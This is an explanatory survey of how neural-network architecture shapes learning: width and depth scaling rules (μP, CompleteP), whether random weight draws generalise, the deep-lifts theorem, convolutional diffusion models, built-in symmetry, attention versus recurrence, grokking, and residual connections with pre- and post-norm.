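Making a network wider can change whether it learns features or trains lazily. In feature learning, the hidden activations for a given input change substantially during training, whereas in lazy training they barely move and the network fits the data through many tiny changes that add up. A lazy network behaves almost like a linear model whose features come from the random initial weights. It can still reach a low training loss, but comparing its representation with another network's mostly measures the effect of its initialisation.

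Suppose a network's output is the sum of contributions from *n* hidden units, divided by √*n*. This scaling keeps the initial output about the same size at every width, because random contributions partly cancel. Training coordinates the changes to these contributions, so they add up. To raise the output by 1, each contribution has to change by only 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. Increasing the width alone therefore pushes the network towards lazy training. If the sum is divided by *n* instead, each contribution has to change by about 1 at every width.

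### Scaling rules for width

Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the maximal update parametrisation (μP) for SGD in 2021 so that networks would learn features at every width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended it to Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step.

A hidden unit with *n* inputs of size about 1 and random initial weights of size 1/√*n* has a weighted sum of about 1. If one Adam step moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by 0.256 at width 256 and by 1.024 at width 1,024. Dividing the learning rate by four at the larger width brings the growth back to 0.256.

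The table applies the μP rules for Adam to this change of width, starting from a learning rate of 0.001. "Spread" means the standard deviation of the initial weights.

| Weights | Rule as width *n* grows | Spread, 256 → 1,024 | Learning rate, 256 → 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden | Keep both fixed | Unchanged | 0.001 → 0.001 |
| Hidden to hidden | Spread 1/√*n*, learning rate 1/*n* | 0.0625 → 0.0313 | 0.001 → 0.00025 |
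| Hidden to output | Spread 1/*n*, learning rate 1/*n* | 0.0039 → 0.00098 | 0.001 → 0.00025 |

An equivalent version keeps the spread and learning rate of the output weights fixed and multiplies the output by 1/*n*. In transformers, μP also divides attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors, rather than by its square root.

With these rules, the best learning rate for a small network is close to the best for a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* tested this on translation, language modelling and image classification. A researcher can therefore tune a small version of each architecture and reuse the settings at full width, which makes it practical to tune them all equally well. The settings do not transfer from one architecture to another.

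### The extension to depth

μP does not say how to adjust a network when its depth changes. In a residual network with L blocks, each block adds its output to the residual stream, so coordinated changes build up across blocks as they do across units. *Don't be lazy* (2025) presents CompleteP, which multiplies each block's output by a factor proportional to 1/L. Going from 32 to 128 layers divides the factor by four and leaves the Adam learning rate unchanged. A rival rule uses 1/√L. This is enough to control random initial contributions, but coordinated changes would still grow by √L, so the rival also has to lower the learning rate. Each block's features then move less as depth grows, and training becomes lazy within the blocks.

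*Don't be lazy* compares the rules on transformers of two shapes.

| Rule | Loss, 32 layers | Loss, 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| μP without depth scaling | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| 1/√L | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| CompleteP (1/L) | 2.286 | 2.330 |

CompleteP saved 11.8% of the compute at 32 layers and 34.4% at 179. The choice of scaling rule also affects comparisons between shallow and deep networks. The deeper transformer's loss is 0.084 higher than the shallower one's under μP but only 0.044 higher under CompleteP, so nearly half of the gap under μP came from the scaling rule.

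### Random weights favour simple functions

Even in a well-matched comparison, the optimiser can affect the result, because one architecture may suit Adam better than another. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have drawn weights at random instead of using an optimiser.

The draws have to be over weights, because a function picked at random from all those that fit the training data does no better than chance on unseen inputs. Many weight settings can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others, so drawing weights with equal probability makes some functions much more likely than others.

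Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this inequality in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They drew up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. A curve fitted to the counts suggested that the probabilities of functions span 39 orders of magnitude, and every common function was simple, as Mingard and colleagues also found later. They also applied a general upper limit on the probability of a function *f*:

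P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

K is an estimate of the function's shortest description in bits, and *a* and *b* depend on the architecture. If *a* is 1, each extra 10 bits of description divides the limit by about 1,000.

### Guess-and-check experiments

Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD picks almost uniformly among the weight settings that fit the training data. Guess-and-check does pick uniformly among them, so comparing it with SGD tests the assumption. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that guess-and-check still generalises under a different loss function but fails with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. These results support the view that guess-and-check's success comes from the architecture.

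But well-tuned SGD does better, as the 96.3% result showed. When Peleg and Hein ran SGD on networks found by guess-and-check, nearly all the networks improved, even though they already classified every training image correctly.

Peleg and Hein then changed the width and depth of three kinds of network. They reasoned that if a change affects SGD and guess-and-check alike, the effect comes from the architecture, and if it affects only SGD, the effect comes from the optimiser. Extra width improved SGD and left guess-and-check almost unchanged. Extra depth made guess-and-check worse, and SGD got worse or stayed level. This reasoning is sensible but not conclusive, since the two methods could decline for different reasons. The experiments also used at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. With 32 images and two classes, random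 guesses would label every image correctly about once in four billion tries.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves results for a simpler problem, where the task is to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements using a product of weight matrices. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns determine all its entries.

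- As width grows, guess-and-check deteriorates until it is no better than ignoring the measurements. The product of very wide random matrices looks like a table of independent random numbers, so matching the measured part reveals nothing about the rest. The proof covers activation functions with f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh.
- As depth grows, guess-and-check improves until it is nearly perfect. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so it already resembles the answer. This proof requires no activation function, a hidden matrix of rank one, and a normalisation that stops the product from shrinking.

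Gradient descent is known to generalise well in at least one of the wide cases, so the optimiser is necessary there. The depth result is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's, so neither result supports a general rule that depth helps or harms.

Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to handle larger training sets. It moves randomly through weight settings while steering away from accuracy levels it has visited often. The amount of steering needed at each level gives an estimate of how many settings have that accuracy. The table shows gradient descent's lead in test accuracy, in percentage points, over a typical weight setting that fits the training data.

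| Network and images | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, digits | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Deeper, digits | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Wider, digits | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Base, clothing | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Deeper, clothing | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Wider, clothing | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The lead shrinks with more data in every row, except between 300 and 600 examples for the deeper network on digits. This could explain why experiments with few examples found a large benefit from SGD while others with more data found little. But the lead is still large at 600 examples, at 5 to 14 points, and these networks had two-valued weights, so it is only a guess that the lead would vanish in ordinary networks with millions of examples.

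### How one small network implies many large ones

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof, based on counting, of why a typical weight setting should generalise. Suppose a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output gives the correct answer to every possible input. Now take a larger network with 100 hidden units, which has 1,000 weights into those units and 100 out of them. Each weight can take one of 16 values, including zero.

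To copy the small network, the larger one needs the right values for 150 weights. These are the 50 incoming weights of five hidden units and all 100 outgoing weights, of which five match the small network and 95 are zero. The other 950 incoming weights can have any value, because they feed units that have no effect on the output. At least one in 16^150 settings, or one in 2^600, therefore computes the correct function.

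That is a tiny share, but with enough examples, bad networks that fit the data become even rarer. A network that errs on at least 5% of inputs has at most a 0.95^*n* chance of classifying *n* independent training examples correctly. With 10,000 examples this is about one in 2^740, so among the settings that fit the data, the good ones outnumber the bad ones by a factor of about 2^140 on average. The good ones begin to outnumber the bad ones at around 8,100 examples. If only one setting of all 1,100 weights were correct, this would take around 60,000. The number of examples needed depends mostly on the size of the small network, even though the random draw does not favour small networks.

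*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves a stronger result for continuous weights and smooth activation functions such as tanh. For the same two network sizes, it guarantees zero error on new inputs after 151 examples. So few examples are enough because each label is an exact real number, and matching it removes one degree of freedom from the weights. The theorem requires noiseless labels and a target the network can represent exactly.

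### The deep-lifts theorem

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) extends the counting argument to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Counting exact copies no longer works, because a continuous random weight has zero probability of equalling a given value. Madhow and Wang therefore let each copied weight vary within a narrow interval around its original value.

Take a small network of width *w* = 10 and a large one of width W = 100. Each pair of neighbouring hidden layers in the large network has 10,000 weights between them:

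- 100 weights approximately copy the small network.
- 900 weights carry signals from the copied units to the 90 extra units. These weights stay close to zero, and the extra units' constants are strongly negative, so the ReLU sets the extra units to zero.
- 9,000 weights carry signals out of the extra units. They can have any permitted value, because they multiply zeros.

If the large network has more layers than the small one, the extra layers pass the copied signals along. Madhow and Wang call these large networks deep lifts. Most of their weights are free, so they occupy a large volume of weight space, and the comparison with bad networks proceeds as before.

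The theorem concerns a network drawn uniformly from all settings of width W and depth D that match every training label to within a tolerance τ. Suppose that some network of width *w* and depth *d* matches the target to within τ/2 on every possible input. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the drawn network is wrong by more than τ is at most of the order of

*wd*WD / *n*

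where *n* is the number of training examples. The factor *w*WD is roughly the number of constrained weights. The factor *d* appears because small errors in the copied weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network needs narrower intervals.

With *w* = 10, *d* = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, the numerator is 30,000. The classical bound uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that an architecture can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, this grows roughly as the number of weights times the depth. Here that is W²D × D, or 1,000,000. With three million examples, the first bound on the error is 1% and the classical bound is 33%.

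These figures ignore constants and logarithms, which are not small. With weights between −1 and 1, ten inputs in the same range and τ = 0.01, the full formula multiplies *w*WD by about 72 rather than by *d* = 3, and then by an unspecified constant. The example shows how the bounds scale but does not predict a real network's error.

Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong, which adds a term of order W*dm*/*n* to the bound for *m* wrong labels. In the example, 1% wrong labels would add about 3 to a bound on a share that cannot exceed 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The result is therefore useful for wide networks only when very few labels are wrong.

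The other assumptions are that the network is fully connected, the training inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the new inputs, and a small network matches the target closely. Another theorem relaxes the last assumption by allowing the small network to fail on a small share of inputs. Nobody knows how small a network could match the target this well for a task such as language modelling.

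Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem does not show that trained networks generalise for this reason. Gradient descent starts from particular weights and follows the slope of the loss instead of drawing uniformly, and in the experiments above it found better networks than a uniform draw did. The bound also gets worse as W grows, so it cannot explain why extra width improved SGD's results. Madhow and Wang present the uniform draw as a way to isolate the part of generalisation that does not depend on the optimiser, and the theorem is strong evidence that such a part exists.

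However, the theorem is not evidence of coherence. Its proof counts large networks that contain a working copy of the small one, but it does not show that a typical network that fits the data contains such a copy.

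## Choosing what to build in: weight sharing, locality, attention and recurrence

Most layers mix information from different positions in the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. In the simplest case, a layer computes

y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j

where x_j is the input at position j, y_i is the output at position i, and W_ij is the weight between them. A fully connected layer lets training set every W_ij separately. Convolution, attention and recurrence each determine these weights in a more restricted way, which makes some functions easy to learn and others hard or impossible.

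### Convolution

A convolution imposes two constraints:

- Locality: W_ij = 0 unless j lies in a small window around i.
- Weight sharing: W_ij depends only on the offset j − i, so every position uses the same weights w_k, where k is the offset.

A fully connected layer that maps a 28 × 28 greyscale image to one output per pixel needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. Locality with a 3 × 3 window reduces this to about 7,000, or nine per output. Weight sharing uses the same nine weights for every output, so the layer needs only nine in total. In practice, layers learn many such sets, one for each pattern they detect.

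Weight sharing also means that shifting the input shifts the representation. If the input moves by s positions, then x′_j = x_(j−s), and the new output is

y′_i = Σ_k w_k x_(i+k−s) = y_(i−s)

This is the old output moved by s. For example, suppose a filter subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, which detects edges:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
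| Output | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Shifted input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

This property is called equivariance. A function f is equivariant to a set of transformations if f(Ux) = U f(x) for every transformation U in the set. It is invariant if f(Ux) = f(x), which a convolutional network can achieve by averaging its final outputs over all positions.

Convolution makes it easy for a network to detect a local pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. However, each 3 × 3 layer extends the receptive field (the part of the input that can affect an output) by one pixel on each side, so eight layers cover only 17 × 17 pixels. A strictly equivariant network also cannot learn that a pattern means one thing at the top of an image and another at the bottom.

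Weight sharing also works for data without a grid. Howard and colleagues describe a network for directed graphs that uses the same weights for every vertex, so its output does not depend on how the vertices are numbered. After training on graphs with 7 and 8 vertices, it could also classify graphs with 9.

### What convolutional diffusion models generate

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To train one, researchers add noise to images and have the network estimate the originals. The best estimate is an average of the training images, weighted towards those closest to the noisy image. As the noise falls, the closest image gets nearly all the weight, so a network that always made the best estimate would generate only copies of its training images.

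Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what the best estimate becomes under the constraints of a convolution:

- With equivariance alone, the model can generate any training image, shifted to any position.
- With locality alone, it compares each small patch with training patches from the same position. Distant parts of the generated image can therefore come from different training images.
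- With both, it can use training patches from any position, so it generates a mosaic of patches.

For example, if the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, the perfect model generates only those two. A model with 3 × 3 patches can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it, such as one with stripes two or more pixels wide. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to images with a fixed set of pixel values. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels but only 512 possible 3 × 3 patches, so good matches for a patch are much easier to find.

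Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of trained convolutional network: ResNets, which use residual connections, and U-Nets, which repeatedly shrink the image and then enlarge it. They used the theory and each network to generate images from the same starting noise, then compared the results. For ResNets, the median r² (1 would be a perfect prediction) was 0.94 on handwritten digits, 0.90 on both clothing and small photographs, and 0.96 on faces. For U-Nets, it was between 0.89 and 0.93 on digits, clothing and small photographs.

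The theory's one adjustable quantity is the patch size at each step, estimated from the trained networks. It shrinks to less than about five pixels late in generation, so parts of an image further apart than that develop independently. This explains why the networks sometimes generate trousers with three legs.

Equivariance is a disadvantage when position matters, as it does for faces, because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph. The ResNet's receptive field was 17 × 17 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, so near the centre it had no information about position. The U-Net's receptive field covered the whole image and the zeros that convolutional networks usually add around the border, which could provide information about position. The U-Net generated more structured faces, and the theory with locality alone predicted them with a median r² of 0.90, better than the theory with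 both constraints.

The U-Net's architecture alone cannot explain its locality, however, because its receptive field covers the whole image. Something in the data or the training must have led it to rely on small patches. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* attributes large models' lack of copying mainly to early stopping, because the training time before copying begins grows in proportion to dataset size. Its U-Nets did begin to copy when trained long enough on 2,048 photographs. Convolution therefore helps explain what a network generates before it starts copying, but it does not always prevent copying.

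The theory is also less accurate for networks with attention. For a U-Net with attention layers, its median r² was 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. The network often generated a coherent object where the theory predicted a patchwork.

### Does built-in symmetry still pay at large scale?

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms. Networks that predict these quantities can have this symmetry built in, or an unconstrained network can learn it by training on randomly rotated copies of the molecules (data augmentation). Researchers disagree about whether building in the symmetry is still worthwhile when data and compute are plentiful.

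Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, give the strongest evidence that it is. They trained four kinds of message-passing network, in which each atom repeatedly combines information from its neighbours, on up to 34 million molecules. The loss followed a power law in training compute C:

loss = F × C^(−γ)

Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute.

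| Network | Geometric features | γ | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Two substitutes for building in the symmetry, data augmentation and a penalty for violating it, did not improve the unconstrained network's exponent γ. When the network was trained for 100 passes over 1% of the data, augmentation prevented overfitting but left γ at about 0.14. The penalty multiplied the compute by six.

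This is good evidence that architecture can matter more as scale grows, but weaker evidence that symmetry is the reason. EGNN and eSEN both build in rotational symmetry, yet EGNN's exponent is much closer to the unconstrained network's. Most of the gain came with richer geometric features, and the exponent also rose within eSEN when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh allowed higher-order ones. They left out ordinary transformers, which were unstable on this task.

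Transformers provide much of the evidence on the other side. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trained a transformer with an extra objective that encourages its internal representations to respect rotations. The transformer performed about as well as the best equivariant networks, and 40% to 60% better than augmentation alone. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that fully unconstrained networks also perform about as well as equivariant ones on large and varied datasets. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2. According to the paper, augmentation has given similar performance in such projects, with simpler code and less computation.

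The two sides partly measure different things. An unconstrained network that uses little compute can match an equivariant one at a given compute budget but improve more slowly as the budget grows. A model whose loss falls faster with compute can also start with a higher loss. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fits, eSEN has a larger exponent than GemNet-OC, but GemNet-OC has the lower loss below about 12 × 10^15 operations. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about small datasets and calls for more systematic comparisons between augmentation and built-in symmetry.

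Models with equal accuracy can differ in how closely they follow a symmetry. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored published models on rotational symmetry. Those with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000, while three unconstrained families scored near zero. In a much smaller experiment, *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) found that augmenting the training data with every rotation closed the gap in task accuracy with built-in symmetry, but never produced exact symmetry.

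Whether to build symmetry in or let the model learn it therefore depends on the application. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) lists physical consistency and efficiency with small datasets as the main reasons to build it in, and lower compute requirements and scalability as the main reasons to learn it. Built-in symmetry seems safer for long simulations, where small symmetry violations could accumulate.

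### Attention and recurrence

Attention computes the weights between positions from their contents:

W_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

In attention, the network computes a query vector q_i from position i and a key vector k_j from position j, both of length d. Position i takes more information from positions whose keys match its query. Training sets how the network computes queries and keys, so the positions it draws on can change with the input. If a text gives Anna's phone number and later asks for it, the query can match the earlier mention wherever it occurred. But attention has no built-in preference for nearby positions, so the network must learn one from data if the task needs it. Comparing every pair of positions also takes a lot of computation, since 4,096 positions have about 17 million pairs.

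Recurrence applies one update at every step:

h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t)

The state h_t holds everything the network retains about the past. This makes it easy to keep a running summary, such as a count or the current position of a chess piece, and the computation per step stays constant. But a state of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b pasts. Reproducing 4,096 arbitrary tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 64,000 bits, so a smaller state cannot do it reliably.

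*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) sets out the theory for three kinds of task:

| Task | Example | Which architecture can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Repeat a phone number from early in a text | Attention can; recurrence fails when the information exceeds its state |
| State tracking | Follow a ball under cups through many swaps | Recurrence with a suitable update can; a transformer of fixed depth cannot for unlimited swaps, if a standard conjecture holds |
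| State-based recall | Follow the swaps, then look up the number listed for the final cup | A hybrid with both kinds of layer can |

Not every recurrent network has an update suited to tracking state. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026), Mamba, a popular recurrent design, cannot solve general state-tracking problems. To track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, for example, a network can multiply its state by −1 each time it reads a one. If the update permits only multipliers between 0 and 1, the state can never change sign.

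*Olmo Hybrid* tested this by training small models on simulated programs. Removing negative multipliers from the recurrent layers had little effect on recall but substantially harmed state tracking and state-based recall. This is useful evidence because the change affects one specific ability and leaves attention unchanged.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested the attention memory and the recurrent state of trained hybrids separately. After a model had read a text, the experimenters kept one, reset the other, and asked a question. They concluded that the model cannot use its recurrent state to look up specific items. A few attention layers may be enough to compensate. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) cites a finding that one attention layer for every three to six linear recurrent layers restores the recall of a full transformer.

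An architecture that can express a task may still fail to learn a solution that works on longer inputs. In theory, a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long strings, but Teney and colleagues' standard transformer failed on strings longer than those in its training data. A recurrent network can apply its update to inputs of any length, but its state may be too small to hold all the information the task requires.

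Copying tests on ordinary text also need a control, because a model given the correct preceding words at each step can guess many of the next ones without remembering the passage. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) therefore compares accuracy when the model has already read the passage with accuracy when it has not.

### Transformers and fully connected networks on parity

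Parity of a hidden subset of bits is a hard test for both transformers and fully connected networks. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained both on strings of d bits, each labelled by whether the sum of a hidden half of its bits is odd. Locality doesn't help because the relevant bits can be anywhere, and changing any one of them reverses the label.

With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both networks reliably learned the rule for 16 bits, although they saw at most about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, the fully connected network could learn the rule for 22 bits, but the transformer got worse. The table shows the transformer's training and test accuracy for 18 bits, where guessing gives 50%.

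| Training examples | With 10,000 steps | With steps in proportion to examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer failed to fit even its training data, but with 100,000 steps it learned the rule perfectly. The decline therefore came from slow optimisation, not an inability to generalise.

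Paren found that the transformer was more robust to deliberately wrong labels than the fully connected network, which often memorised them. The transformer was more sensitive to the number of bits. Paren attributes both results to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, as Paren acknowledges. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and a lower learning rate. It also used weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), while the fully connected network used neither. Both techniques discourage memorisation, so they could explain the transformer's tolerance of wrong labels. An obvious next experiment is to train the fully connected network with both techniques.

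### Activation functions

The activation function can also change a representation substantially. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, compared ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes. For illustration, the clusters could be cats and dogs, labelled "mammal", and eagles and owls, labelled "bird".

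Both kinds of network learned the labels, but their hidden layers differed. The tanh networks mostly kept the distinction between mammals and birds and lost much of the rest. The ReLU networks kept more of the original arrangement of the four clusters. During training, a grouping the network had not learned, such as cats and eagles against dogs and owls, became easier to decode from the ReLU networks and harder to decode from the tanh networks.

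The cause is the slope f′ of the activation function. Gradient descent changes a hidden unit's incoming weights w in proportion to

Σ_i ε_i f′(w · x_i) x_i

where ε_i combines the error on input i with the unit's outgoing weight. Suppose a unit that supports the answer "mammal" already responds strongly to cats but not to dogs. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, so training makes the unit respond even more to cats. With tanh, the slope is close to 0 for cats, because the function has levelled off, and larger for dogs. Training therefore makes the unit respond to dogs too, until it represents mammals in general.

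Tanh thus represented the trained concept more coherently, while ReLU preserved information that a different task might need. But when no straight boundary could separate the classes, neither function produced a hidden layer organised by label. Tanh networks also became more like ReLU networks with enough noise in the training inputs.

Later work focused on which functions an activation makes easy. Paren cites a 2025 study that designed activation functions to favour complex functions over simple ones. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a proof by Tianlong Huang and Zhiyuan Li about modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. Because sine and modular addition are both periodic, a network with sine activations can do this at a constant width, whereas a ReLU network needs more units as the modulus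 grows.

### Two architectural changes that affect grokking

Modular addition is also the standard task for studying grokking. Two 2026 studies changed the architecture of a one-layer transformer and measured how soon it generalised on addition modulo 113.

*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) tests how the position of layer normalisation affects when a transformer generalises. Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, and is better known for stabilising training. The network generalised soonest with normalisation only on the inputs to its fully connected part. Normalising all the inputs to attention helped only slightly, and normalising only those used for queries and keys prevented generalisation within 10,000 passes through the data. These results are averages over five random seeds.

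Singh and colleagues argue that the fully connected part can memorise examples by using the length of its input vector. To test this, they took a network trained without normalisation and measured its loss at each stage of training with those vectors rescaled to length 1. Rescaling greatly increased the training loss while the network was memorising, but had less effect as it began to generalise. Normalising queries and keys did harm by concentrating attention on too few positions, since addition needs both numbers. The variants that generalised all developed similar periodic representations, so the position of normalisation mainly affected how soon the network found this kind of solution.

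Yildirim imposed a stricter constraint by rescaling the residual stream to length 1 before and after every operation:

h ← h / ‖h‖

A related constraint limited the size of the network's outputs. Yildirim ran ten seeds of each network, with the same weight decay, on modular addition, modular multiplication and the composition of permutations of five objects. The table shows the average number of passes before generalisation.

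| Task | Layer normalisation | Spherical constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, learning rate 0.0001 | 54,160 | 2,400 |
| Addition, learning rate 0.0006 | 7,800 | 1,560 |
| Multiplication | 28,220 | 2,320 |
| Permutations, learning rate 0.001 | 39,900, in 8 of 10 runs | Never, in 10 runs of up to 100,000 passes |

The spherical network was faster in every comparison on addition and multiplication, but the size of the benefit depended on tuning. On addition, it was 23 times faster at the lower learning rate and 5 times faster at the higher one. On permutations, it fitted the training data perfectly but stayed near chance on the test set.

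### Must a built-in bias match the task?

Yildirim concludes that a constraint helps only when it matches the symmetry of the task. In modular addition, a network can place the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock, and add by rotating. Only the angle matters, so fixing the vector's length removes nothing useful. Permutations have a different structure because the order in which they are applied matters. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first.

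The failure on permutations is strong evidence that the spherical constraint doesn't help optimisation in general, but weaker evidence that mismatched symmetry caused the failure. A permutation can act on a vector by reordering its coordinates, which leaves its length unchanged, so a sphere with enough dimensions can represent the structure of this task, and Yildirim does not claim otherwise. The spherical network could instead have failed because of its training settings, since Yildirim reports no separate search for good ones on permutations.

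Another of Yildirim's experiments fits the claim less well. Forcing attention to weight all positions equally removed the delay on addition, where order does not matter. But networks with equal attention and layer normalisation still peaked at about 99% test accuracy on permutations, where order matters. Each permutation's input vector presumably encoded its position in the sequence, which would have compensated for the equal attention weights.

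A built-in constraint that matches the data poorly can also do less harm if the model can loosen it. Yildirim discusses nGPT, a transformer that keeps its vectors on a sphere but has learnable scaling factors that can partly undo this constraint. Language has no single known symmetry for a sphere to match, but nGPT's developers reported that it trained 4 to 20 times faster on language.

The claim that a bias helps only when it matches the task is therefore too strong, though a rigid constraint does seem risky when the task's structure is unknown. The claim is also circular if researchers judge the match by whether the constraint helped. To test it better, they could choose several tasks of similar difficulty, with order mattering in only some of them, predict how the constraint will affect each, and tune every network separately.

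## Choosing residual connections and normalisation for stable training

In a deep network, signals pass forward through many layers, and gradients pass back through the same layers. If each of 60 layers multiplies a signal by 1.05, the signal grows to about 19 times its original size, while a factor of 0.95 shrinks it to about 5%. Gradients compound in the same way, so factors only slightly above or below 1 can make the updates to early layers enormous or negligible. Residual connections and normalisation help control this growth and shrinkage.

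### How a residual connection preserves signals and gradients

Each block of a residual network updates the residual stream as follows:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l)

Here x_l is the stream before block l, and F_l is the block's computation. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

x_L = x_l + F_l(x_l) + F_(l+1)(x_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(x_(L−1))

The signal x_l therefore reaches layer L unchanged, with the outputs of the blocks in between added to it.

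Gradients have a similar path. Treat the stream as a single number, and let s₁ and s₂ be the slopes of two consecutive blocks, meaning how much each block's output changes per unit of change in its input. A small change in the stream before both blocks changes the stream after them by a factor of

(1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) = 1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂

The 1 comes from the path that bypasses both blocks. Without residual connections, only s₁s₂ would remain. If each of 60 blocks has a slope of 0.05, a network without residual connections multiplies the gradient by about 10^−78, which is too small for the early layers to learn. The residual network multiplies it by 1.05^60, or about 19.

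Residual connections therefore protect well against vanishing gradients but not against growing ones, so the network also needs a way to limit the blocks' outputs and slopes. CompleteP does this by shrinking each block's output more in deeper networks, but normalisation is more common.

### Normalising before or after each block

The original transformer of 2017 normalised the stream after adding each block's output (post-norm). Most later language models normalise only the copy of the stream that enters the block (pre-norm):

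- Post-norm: x_(l+1) = Norm(x_l + F_l(x_l))
- Pre-norm: x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(Norm(x_l))

An idealised example shows what this changes. Suppose the stream starts at size 1, Norm rescales a vector to size 1, and each block adds an update of size 1 at right angles to the stream. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared sizes add up. After 99 blocks:

| | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stream | 10 | 1 |
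| Factor on the direct path from the input | 1 | About 10^−15 |
| First block's share of the squared size | 1% | About 10^−28 % |
| Last block's share of the squared size | 1% | 50% |

In the pre-norm network, activations grow with depth, but the direct path stays intact. This growth also lowers the slopes of later blocks, so gradients grow slowly. Once the stream has size 10, for example, a small change in it changes the next block's normalised input by only a tenth as much.

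Post-norm keeps activations at a constant size by dividing the sum by √2 after every block. This also divides the direct path by √2 each time, until almost nothing is left of it. Gradients can still reach the early layers through the blocks, but they depend on how the blocks behave. Changing the last block's output by a given amount also alters the final normalised representation about seven times as much as in the pre-norm network. This helps explain why post-norm transformers usually need a warm-up, a period of small learning rates at the start of training.

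With pre-norm, each deep block makes little difference to a residual stream that is already large, so extra layers can help less than their added compute suggests. *DeRes* (Cheng, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, describes the same effect as later outputs diluting the features from early layers. Trained blocks can learn to make larger updates or to reinforce earlier ones, so their real shares of the stream are less even than in the example.

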